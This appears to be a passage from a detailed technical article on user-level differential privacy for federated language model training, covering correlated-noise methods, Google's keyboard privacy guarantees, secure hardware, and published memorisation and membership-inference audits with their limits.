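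The spacing between a user's rounds also matters, as the matrix C shows. If a user takes part in rounds 1 and 2 of the half-subtraction example, the observer recovers contributions of 1, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Their squares add up to 3.95, about three times the value for a single participation. If the user takes part in rounds 1 and 4 instead, the squares add up to 2.58, a little less than twice the single-participation value. The zCDP parameter ρ grows by the same factors. Adding neighbouring updates cancels part of the noise but none of the user's contribution, so participations close together are easier to detect.

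The accountant for such a method therefore needs the largest number of times any device took part and the smallest number of rounds between two participations by the same device. A training system can enforce or measure both, unlike a random draw.

### From banded matrices to BLTs

One widely studied version, *BandMF*, uses a computer search to find a good C whose non-zero entries lie in a band next to the diagonal. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that BandMF lowered ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 for one of Google's keyboard models when nothing else changed. But the developer has to estimate the number of rounds and the spacing before training. If devices return sooner than expected, BandMF quickly becomes less efficient. It also has to store as many past noise vectors as the band is wide, often several hundred.

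McMahan, Xu and Zhang therefore adapted *buffered linear Toeplitz* matrices, or BLTs, to training in which users take part several times. The server keeps a few buffers, each as large as the model. In every round it subtracts a fixed multiple of each buffer from the fresh noise to get the correlated noise, then shrinks each buffer by a fixed factor and adds the correlated noise to it. The half-subtraction rule is a BLT with one buffer, where both the multiple and the shrinking factor are one half. Google uses four buffers, so eight numbers define the scheme. For a model with 6.4 million parameters, the buffers hold about 26 million numbers, while BandMF with a band of 400 would need 2.6 billion.

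In a Stack Overflow simulation with 2,052 rounds, up to six participations per user and ε = 2, BandMF reached 23.21 percent accuracy, a four-buffer BLT 23.13 and an improved version of the tree 22.54. Conditions were ideal for BandMF because the researchers knew the number of rounds and the exact spacing in advance. On real phones, where they had to guess the spacing, BLTs gave the better trade-off.

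### Guarantees on Google's keyboard

Google's keyboard app, Gboard, is the largest documented test of these methods. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* credits correlated noise with enabling the first production neural network trained directly on user data and announced with a formal privacy guarantee. The 2022 model predicts the next word in Spanish. Xu and colleagues then extended the approach to more than twenty language models.

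Their system puts a timer on every phone. After taking part, a phone can't do so again for a set period, for example 48 or 144 hours. The server waits for at least 6,500 phones in each round and uses a noise multiplier of 7. Once training ends, the researchers work out the largest number of participations and the smallest spacing from the record of the rounds. These are four of the next-word models, with zCDP converted to ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰:

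| Model | Estimated devices | Timer | Rounds | Most participations | Smallest spacing | zCDP | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 144 h | 3,600 | 3 | 909 | 0.45 | 6.2 |
| English, US | 13 million | 48 h | 2,800 | 7 | 371 | 1.31 | 11.2 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 144 h | 1,900 | 3 | 526 | 0.35 | 5.4 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 48 h | 530 | 8 | 54 | 1.86 | 13.7 |

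The Brazilian model trained for more rounds than the American one but has a much better privacy guarantee, mainly because its timer was three times as long. There was a limit to how much a longer timer could have helped in Portugal, because with 830,000 devices and 6,500 per round, the server runs out of new devices after about 128 rounds.

Privacy didn't noticeably reduce the quality of these models. The Brazilian and American models were about as accurate as the non-private neural networks they replaced. In Portugal and four other European countries, the private networks were 8 to 12 percent more accurate than the word-frequency models Google had used until then. The guarantees apply to each device, so a person with two phones gets weaker protection. Also, ε doesn't account for a modest amount of tuning.

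BLTs later improved the guarantees at similar accuracy. McMahan, Xu and Zhang compared them with the earlier methods on models that re-rank the keyboard's suggestions:

| Model | Earlier noise | ε, earlier | ε, BLT | Accuracy, earlier | Accuracy, BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil | BandMF | 1.32 | 1.25 | 13.77% | 13.86% |
| Spanish, Spain | BandMF | 4.82 | 3.46 | 14.07% | 13.98% |
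| Indonesian | Tree | 9.29 | 3.93 | 5.80% | 5.87% |
| Portuguese, Portugal | Tree | 11.27 | 10.19 | 13.58% | 13.76% |

In the two Brazilian runs, no device took part more than once in 2,000 rounds, which explains the low ε. Doubling the cohort to about 12,000 and raising the noise in proportion lowered ε further, to 0.98, even though some devices took part twice. By May 2025, Google had replaced all its federated keyboard language models with differentially private ones. Their guarantees still vary widely. Google launched the Brazilian model at ε = 1.23 and the Mexican Spanish model at ε = 11.58.

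### Hiding single updates from the server

In DP-FTRL as Google first used it, the server receives each phone's clipped update and adds noise only to the sum. The guarantee limits what people can learn from the model, but someone with access to the server could look at a single update. *Secure aggregation* uses cryptography to prevent this. In the basic protocol, each pair of phones agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum.

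The protocol works on whole numbers, so each phone has to scale up its update and randomly round each coordinate. Rounding can make the update slightly longer than the clipping limit, so Xu and colleagues used a larger limit in their privacy calculation. They trained the Spanish model and a version of the American English model this way. The secure American model had a zCDP of 0.25 after 1,360 rounds, compared with 1.31 for the ordinary one. Its guarantee was stronger because it trained for half as many rounds with a timer three times as long.

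Secure aggregation also doesn't restore the privacy gain from sampling, because it hides what each phone sent but not which phones took part. Here the server still had access to the exact sum and had to be trusted to add the noise. Training was notably slower, which is a problem for a method that needs thousands of phones per round.

### Training on encrypted uploads

Google Research announced a different kind of system on October 2, 2026, in a blog post with the same title as Daly and colleagues' paper. Phones upload their encrypted training data instead of training on it themselves, and a program trains the model inside a *trusted execution environment*. This is a part of a server's hardware that isolates a program from the server's operator and can prove which program it is running.

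1. Google publishes the training program and the rules for its use in a public log.
2. Before uploading, a phone checks that the log contains both these rules and the software of the service that manages the encryption keys. That service also runs in secure hardware.
3. The phone encrypts its data and ties it to the published rules.
4. The key service gives the decryption keys only to the programs that the rules name, and only for a limited time.
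5. The program trains the model and releases only results with noise.

Outside experts can read the program and check that it clips, adds noise and schedules devices as Google claims. With the old system, phone owners had no way to check what the server did. The new system also prevents the program from repeating a round after a crash if it has already released that round's result, because two results for the same round with different noise would reveal more than one result would.

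Because all the data arrives before training begins, the program can choose who takes part in each round without waiting for phones to become available. For the Japanese keyboard model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them in training. The old system had used data from 8.5 million devices in 38 days. The number of available devices was similar, but a phone does much less work to prepare an upload than to train, so interruptions rarely prevented uploads.

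The program also spaces each device's participations as far apart as possible. For an English model, 11.8 million uploads are enough for about 1,800 rounds, at 6,500 uploads per round, before any device has to take part again. Compared with the old system over 5,000 rounds, the most times any device took part fell from 8 to 3, and the shortest gap between a device's participations rose from 561 rounds to 1,822. To reach a zCDP of 0.232, the new system needs a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead of the 9.54 the old one would have needed.

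Google compared an English model from the new system with its production model in a live test, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model had a zCDP of 0.215 and the old one 0.641, after an adjustment so that both figures assume the same noise mechanism. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the simple conversion gives an ε of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one, and the exact conversion for Gaussian noise gives about 4.1 and 7.5. The threefold reduction in zCDP thus cuts ε by a bit less than half. Typing speed and the share of words people corrected stayed about the same. The new model took three weeks to train instead of two months.

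### What the secure hardware can't yet do

Google has so far used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters. Larger models need graphics processors, and only the newest of these, such as Nvidia's B200, fully support secure execution. Nvidia's H100 and H200 must pass data through encrypted buffers, which slows training considerably. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that training language models entirely on secure CPUs takes 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary private training on graphics processors.

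Ge and colleagues propose letting ordinary graphics processors compute the gradients while a secure CPU adds the noise and rechecks a random part of the work. This adds only 4.4 to 14.9 percent to the training time. However, they designed it for a company that already holds the data and has to prove that it trained privately. The graphics processors handle the data unencrypted, so the design wouldn't give phone owners the confidentiality that Google's system is meant to provide.

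Current secure hardware also has weaknesses, as Daly and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, an operator may be able to infer something about the data from side channels such as timing or memory use. A serious break could also expose more than before, because the old system sent updates computed from people's text, while the new one stores the text itself on Google's servers and relies on encryption and secure hardware to protect it.

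The program could easily select uploads at random, but the system doesn't yet benefit from sampling because the operator can see which uploads the program uses in each round, even though it can't read them. Daly and colleagues suggest that the program could either shuffle the uploads in a verifiable way or load more than it needs in each round and secretly use only some of them.

Google would then need a privacy proof that covers random selection and correlated noise together. The usual accountants for sampling add up the losses of independent rounds, which isn't valid when the noise in one round depends on earlier noise. Dong and Ganesh offer a solution for banded matrices. In each round, the program selects every user with a fixed probability but skips those who took part within the width of the band. A user's participations then never overlap in the privacy calculation, and the accountant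 can estimate the total loss by simulation. In their experiments, this needed less noise than earlier ways of combining sampling with correlated noise at moderate and large ε. At small ε, an older method did better, but only because the new estimate has to include a margin for simulation error. BLTs don't have a band, so Google would have to change its noise again to use this proof.

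## What the guarantee does and does not promise a person

Google's keyboard models have ε values from about 1 to 14, and the Reddit experiment had an ε of 4.63. Whether such a guarantee protects someone depends on what an attacker wants to know, how easily the attacker could guess it without the model, and whether anyone else's text contains it.

### What an attacker can learn at a given ε

Suppose an attacker believes there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a developer trained a model on a certain person's text. If we ignore δ, seeing the model can multiply these odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 they become at most 2.72 to 9, which is a probability of 2.72/11.72, or 23 percent. At ε = 4.63 they can reach 102.5 to 9, or 92 percent. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar example in which ε = 5 turns a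 10 percent suspicion into 94 percent certainty.

With Gaussian noise, the attacker's advantage is usually much smaller than this ceiling. *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) calculates an attacker's expected advantage from the overlap between two normal distributions, one with the person's data and one without. The last column below applies the same idea to plain Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁹.

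| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 10% | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Best average success against Gaussian noise, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 73% | 54% |
| 4.63 | 92% | 99.0% | 65% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 99.97% | 74% |

Even at ε = 8, the best possible attack on Gaussian noise is wrong about a quarter of the time on average. In rare cases, though, the noise hides so little that the attacker can be almost certain.

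Taking part in training can itself be sensitive, for example when a model is trained only on people with a rare disease (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023, *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*). But for most keyboard users, what they typed matters more. An attacker with one guess at a four-digit door code has at most about a 1 percent chance of success at ε = 4.63, compared with the almost 30 percent at ε = 8 calculated earlier. For a random password with a trillion possibilities, the chance at ε = 8 is only about 3 in a billion, plus δ. An ε between 4 and 8 therefore protects a hard-to-guess secret much better than a yes-or-no fact, for which the assurance is weak.

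### Planted phrases in a production keyboard

Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020), in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, tested memorisation in a Spanish model for Google's keyboard. They trained it with DP-FedAvg for 2,000 rounds, with 20,000 phones in each round. They also added 189 simulated devices carrying 27 secret phrases, each made of five random words. Each phrase appeared on 1, 4 or 16 devices and made up 1, 14 or all 200 of the sentences on each device.

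They then attacked the model in two ways. One attack compared the model's probability for the last three words of a phrase with its probabilities for two million random alternatives. The other gave the model the first two words and checked whether the rest was among its five likeliest continuations. There were three phrases for each setting:

| Devices sharing the phrase | Copies per device | Best rank among 2 million | Phrases extracted |
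|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 637,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 14 | 1,600 | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 200 | 270,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 281,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 200 | 263 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 3,700 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 14 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 16 | 200 | 1 | 3 of 3 |

No phrase that was on only one device could be extracted from the model, even when the device held nothing else and the phrase came up about 230,000 times in training. A user-level method should provide this protection. But the model memorised every phrase that was on 16 devices with at least 14 copies on each.

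Ramaswamy and colleagues claimed no formal ε because they couldn't verify how the server sampled phones. If it had sampled uniformly from four million phones, ε would have been 5.36. That figure wouldn't have covered the simulated devices, because each took part about 1,150 times, compared with about ten times expected for a real phone. If the analysis doesn't assume secret sampling, the noise in this run gives an ε above 1,000 for 1,150 rounds. The formal guarantee for these devices was therefore practically useless, but both attacks on phrases held by a single device still failed.

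The experiment was run only once, and Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a cleverer attack, such as one that inspects the model's parameters, might reveal more. Random words may also represent real secrets poorly. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that the risk of memorisation depends greatly on how a planted text embeds its secret, and it remains uncertain what recovering planted secrets implies for other training records.

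### Estimating ε from one training run

An auditor can also turn an attacker's error rates into an estimate of ε. If an attack wrongly flags a fraction FPR of non-participants and misses a fraction FNR of participants, then ε must be at least

max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }.

For example, an attack that flags 60 percent of participants and 5 percent of non-participants is possible only if ε is at least ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5.

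Measuring error rates this way used to require training a model thousands of times. Andrew and colleagues do it during a single run by adding 1,000 artificial users. Each one always sends an update of the maximum size clipping allows, in its own random direction. In a model with millions of parameters, a random direction is almost perpendicular to every other update, so the model should move that way only if the artificial user took part. After training, the researchers measure how closely the model lines up with each direction and compare the results with what they would expect by chance.

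The test used a next-word model for Stack Overflow with 341,000 real users, each of whom took part in one of 2,048 training rounds. Adding the artificial users lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

| Proven ε | Estimate if the attacker sees every round | Estimate if the attacker sees only the final model |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
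| 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

One estimate is higher than the proven limit, so these figures are approximate. Andrew and colleagues stress that the estimates are not formal worst-case bounds. The estimates also rose sharply when the artificial users took part two, four or eight times, which supports limiting how often each phone participates.

None of these runs had a proven ε between 1 and 10. The closest was a character-recognition model with a proven ε of 12. Its estimated ε was 1.50 with every round visible and 0.74 with only the final model visible.

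### Recognising a person by their writing

An attacker who has none of the text a person contributed to training may still have other text by that person. Kandpal and colleagues tested whether this other text is enough to detect that the person's writing was used. Their attack measures how much more likely each text is under the fine-tuned model than under the original model, then averages over the texts. A high score suggests that the person's writing was in the training data.

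The attack was tested on GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned without differential privacy. It gives each person a score meant to be higher if their data was used in the fine-tuning. The chance that a random participant scored higher than a random non-participant was 88 percent for Enron emails, 66 percent for news sites and 56 percent for Reddit users, where 50 percent means the attack is useless. The Enron data had only 136 senders, so each made up a large share of it, and emails contain names and signatures that make a sender easy to recognise. With a single email per person, the chance was still 73 percent.

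A short habitual phrase also makes people easier to detect. Adding the same ten tokens to all of a Reddit user's comments raised the figure from 56 to 65 percent. Model size hardly mattered, as a 1.3-billion-parameter version gave almost the same result on news sites.

Record-level privacy helped only partly. At an ε of 2, it lowered the figure for Enron from 88 to 65 percent and made the model's predictions clearly worse. Capping contributions worked better for artificial news sites with a shared phrase. Cutting each site from 100 documents to five lowered the figure from 77 percent to nearly chance. Kandpal and colleagues conclude that a cap is practical only when a developer has many users.

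The experiments didn't test user-level privacy, but we can calculate what it would guarantee. With plain Gaussian noise and δ = 10⁻⁹, no attack could be expected to score above 55 percent at a user-level ε of 1, 71 percent at 4.63 or 81 percent at 8. Even ε = 8 would rule out an attack as successful as the one on the Enron emails. It wouldn't rule out attacks as successful as the weaker ones on news sites and Reddit users, which were made against models with no privacy protection.

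### Why attacks find less than ε allows

One explanation is that the proven bound is loose. The proof covers an attacker who knows everyone else's data and sees the model after every round, while most real attackers see only the finished model. In the Stack Overflow run with a proven ε of 100, the estimated ε was 89.4 for an attacker who saw every round but only 1.18 for one who saw the final model. Both estimates used similar attacks, so most of the difference probably comes from what the attacker could see.

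The estimated ε also depends on what the attacker knows. In the run with a proven ε of 30, the estimate was only 2.69 even when the attacker could see every round. The proof assumes the attacker knows which round the person took part in, but the simulated attacker had to search all 2,048.

The other explanation is that the attacks are weak. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) created better texts to plant by having a language model write plausible office emails with unusually random word choices. Such emails are distinctive but still easy for a model to learn. They planted each one once among the Enron emails and fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B with record-level clipping and very little noise.

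Only the new kind of planted text showed worrying leakage, defined as μ above 1.35, so an auditor using any older kind would have missed the problem. At μ = 1.35, an attacker can detect 75 percent of the planted texts while wrongly flagging 25 percent of texts that weren't planted.

The same experiment supports the first explanation. The proven μ was about 13,000, or 572 under a more realistic assumption about how often each text enters a batch. But some of the gap between the proven and measured μ comes from a limit of the audit. *UniAud* (2025) explains that the number of observations limits the largest ε an audit can demonstrate, even if the attacker guesses right every time. With 3,000 planted texts and 3,000 for comparison, Mitchell and colleagues could not have measured a μ above 7.17.

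A successful attack proves that a model leaks. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is safe, because attacks improve and a company can't recall a model that millions of phones have already downloaded. A low audit result is good evidence about present attacks, but only the proven ε also limits what future attacks can reveal.

### Secrets that several people know

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), Brown, Lee and colleagues object that even a perfect user-level guarantee protects the wrong thing. In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob tells Charlie. User-level privacy limits the effect of Alice's messages on the model, but the model can still learn about her divorce from other people's messages, such as Bob's.

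Someone who contributes no data can also be exposed. Brown and colleagues found an Enron email in which an employee gave a colleague his wife's social security number, which she could not have protected by withholding her own data.

The guarantee weakens as more people share a secret, even though the secret may be just as sensitive. For example, more than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for over a year before publication. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculate that a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸ for one user becomes ε = 16 and δ = 0.53 for 16 users. Adding up δ more carefully gives about 0.05, but ε = 16 still allows including the 16 users' data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of almost nine million.

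With Gaussian noise, protection declines less abruptly as the group grows. Suppose a family's door code appears in the messages of all four members. If the guarantee for one person is ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁹, an attacker trying to tell whether the family's messages were in the data succeeds at most 64 percent of the time on average, compared with 54 percent for one person. For a group of 16, the limit is 93 percent. At ε = 8, the limit for the family of four is over 99 percent.

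Extending the protected unit to whole conversations would cover Bob's replies to Alice, but Brown and colleagues point out that it wouldn't cover his later conversation with Charlie, and that it is harder to implement when the messages are on different phones. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues' definition for records with several owners has the same limit, because it protects only the owners that the developer lists. To protect the secret itself, the developer would have to find every message that refers to it.

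Defenders of differential privacy can reply that it was designed to limit the consequences of a person's own participation, as in Dwork and Roth's smoking example. A model also has to learn phrases that many people use. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that serving smaller communities well can require learning what a sufficiently large group types. A rule based only on the number of people cannot distinguish a local expression from a secret that the same number of people know.

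Brown and colleagues accept that training with differential privacy is better for an individual than training without it, and that the true leakage is often well below the bound. They mainly object to calling the result "privacy-preserving". They would rather train models on text intended for the public and then adapt them to each user's private text on that user's device. This would avoid sharing secrets between users, but a keyboard could no longer learn from how other people type.

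People also want models to judge who should receive a piece of information. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes early tests of this ability. In one, researchers gave models email addresses and phone numbers with instructions not to share them, then asked for them. GPT-3.5 often revealed them, and GPT-4 did so less often. These tests concern information in a prompt, so they don't show whether a model would reveal private information it had memorised in training.

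### Several devices or accounts

A user-level guarantee applies to whatever the developer counts as a user. In Kandpal and colleagues' datasets, a user is a Reddit username, an email address or a web domain. In Google's keyboard guarantees, each device is a user, so someone with a phone and a tablet counts as two.

For plain Gaussian noise with ε = 4.63 per device, a second device raises an attacker's best average success rate from 65 to 78 percent. At ε = 8, a second device raises it from 74 to 90 percent. Only one of the nine planted phrases shared by four devices could be extracted from the model, which suggests that a few devices might not be enough for extraction in practice. But a person's real devices would share much more than one phrase.

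A developer could link a person's devices through a signed-in account and limit their combined contribution, but the developer would then have to know which devices belong to the same person, which some people might consider a privacy problem in itself. Otherwise, the developer can choose an ε per device that is low enough to leave a reasonable guarantee for someone with two or three devices. Sharing a tablet does not weaken a family's protection, because the guarantee for the device covers all of them together.

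### Whom the user has to trust

A model's ε doesn't limit what the company or its machines can see during training, and this differs greatly between methods.

| Method | Who can read personal data or single updates | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| DP-FedAvg or DP-FTRL without secure aggregation | The server can read updates | The server, to protect the updates and add the noise |
| The same methods with secure aggregation | Nobody, if the cryptography works | The cryptography, and the server or phones that add the noise |
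| PATE or capped records in a data centre | The developer can read all the data | The developer |
| Voting with several vote counters | Nobody, if most counters are honest | The counters, and other users to add their share of the noise |
| Training in secure hardware | Nobody, if the hardware is secure | The chips, the published program and the people who check it |

Ramaswamy and colleagues explicitly assume a trusted server. Daly and colleagues explain that with Google's older system, phone owners could check only the software on their own phones, and even that took substantial effort. Voting replaces trust in one company with trust that the counters won't collude, which gives little protection if the same company runs all of them.

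The program that Google publishes for its newer system can enforce a privacy limit. An example in Daly and colleagues' paper sets a maximum zCDP of 0.58, which converts to an ε of about 7.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The program can also load processing steps that Google keeps secret. These don't weaken the differential privacy guarantee if the program applies them separately to each user's data, but side channels could leak information. The system enforces the time limit on the decryption keys only on a best-effort basis.

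Andrew and colleagues found the least leakage when attackers saw only the final model. Secure hardware could also bring attackers closer to that situation, because the program can keep intermediate models inside the hardware. Google's system allows programs to release intermediate models during training, so a developer would have to choose not to release them.
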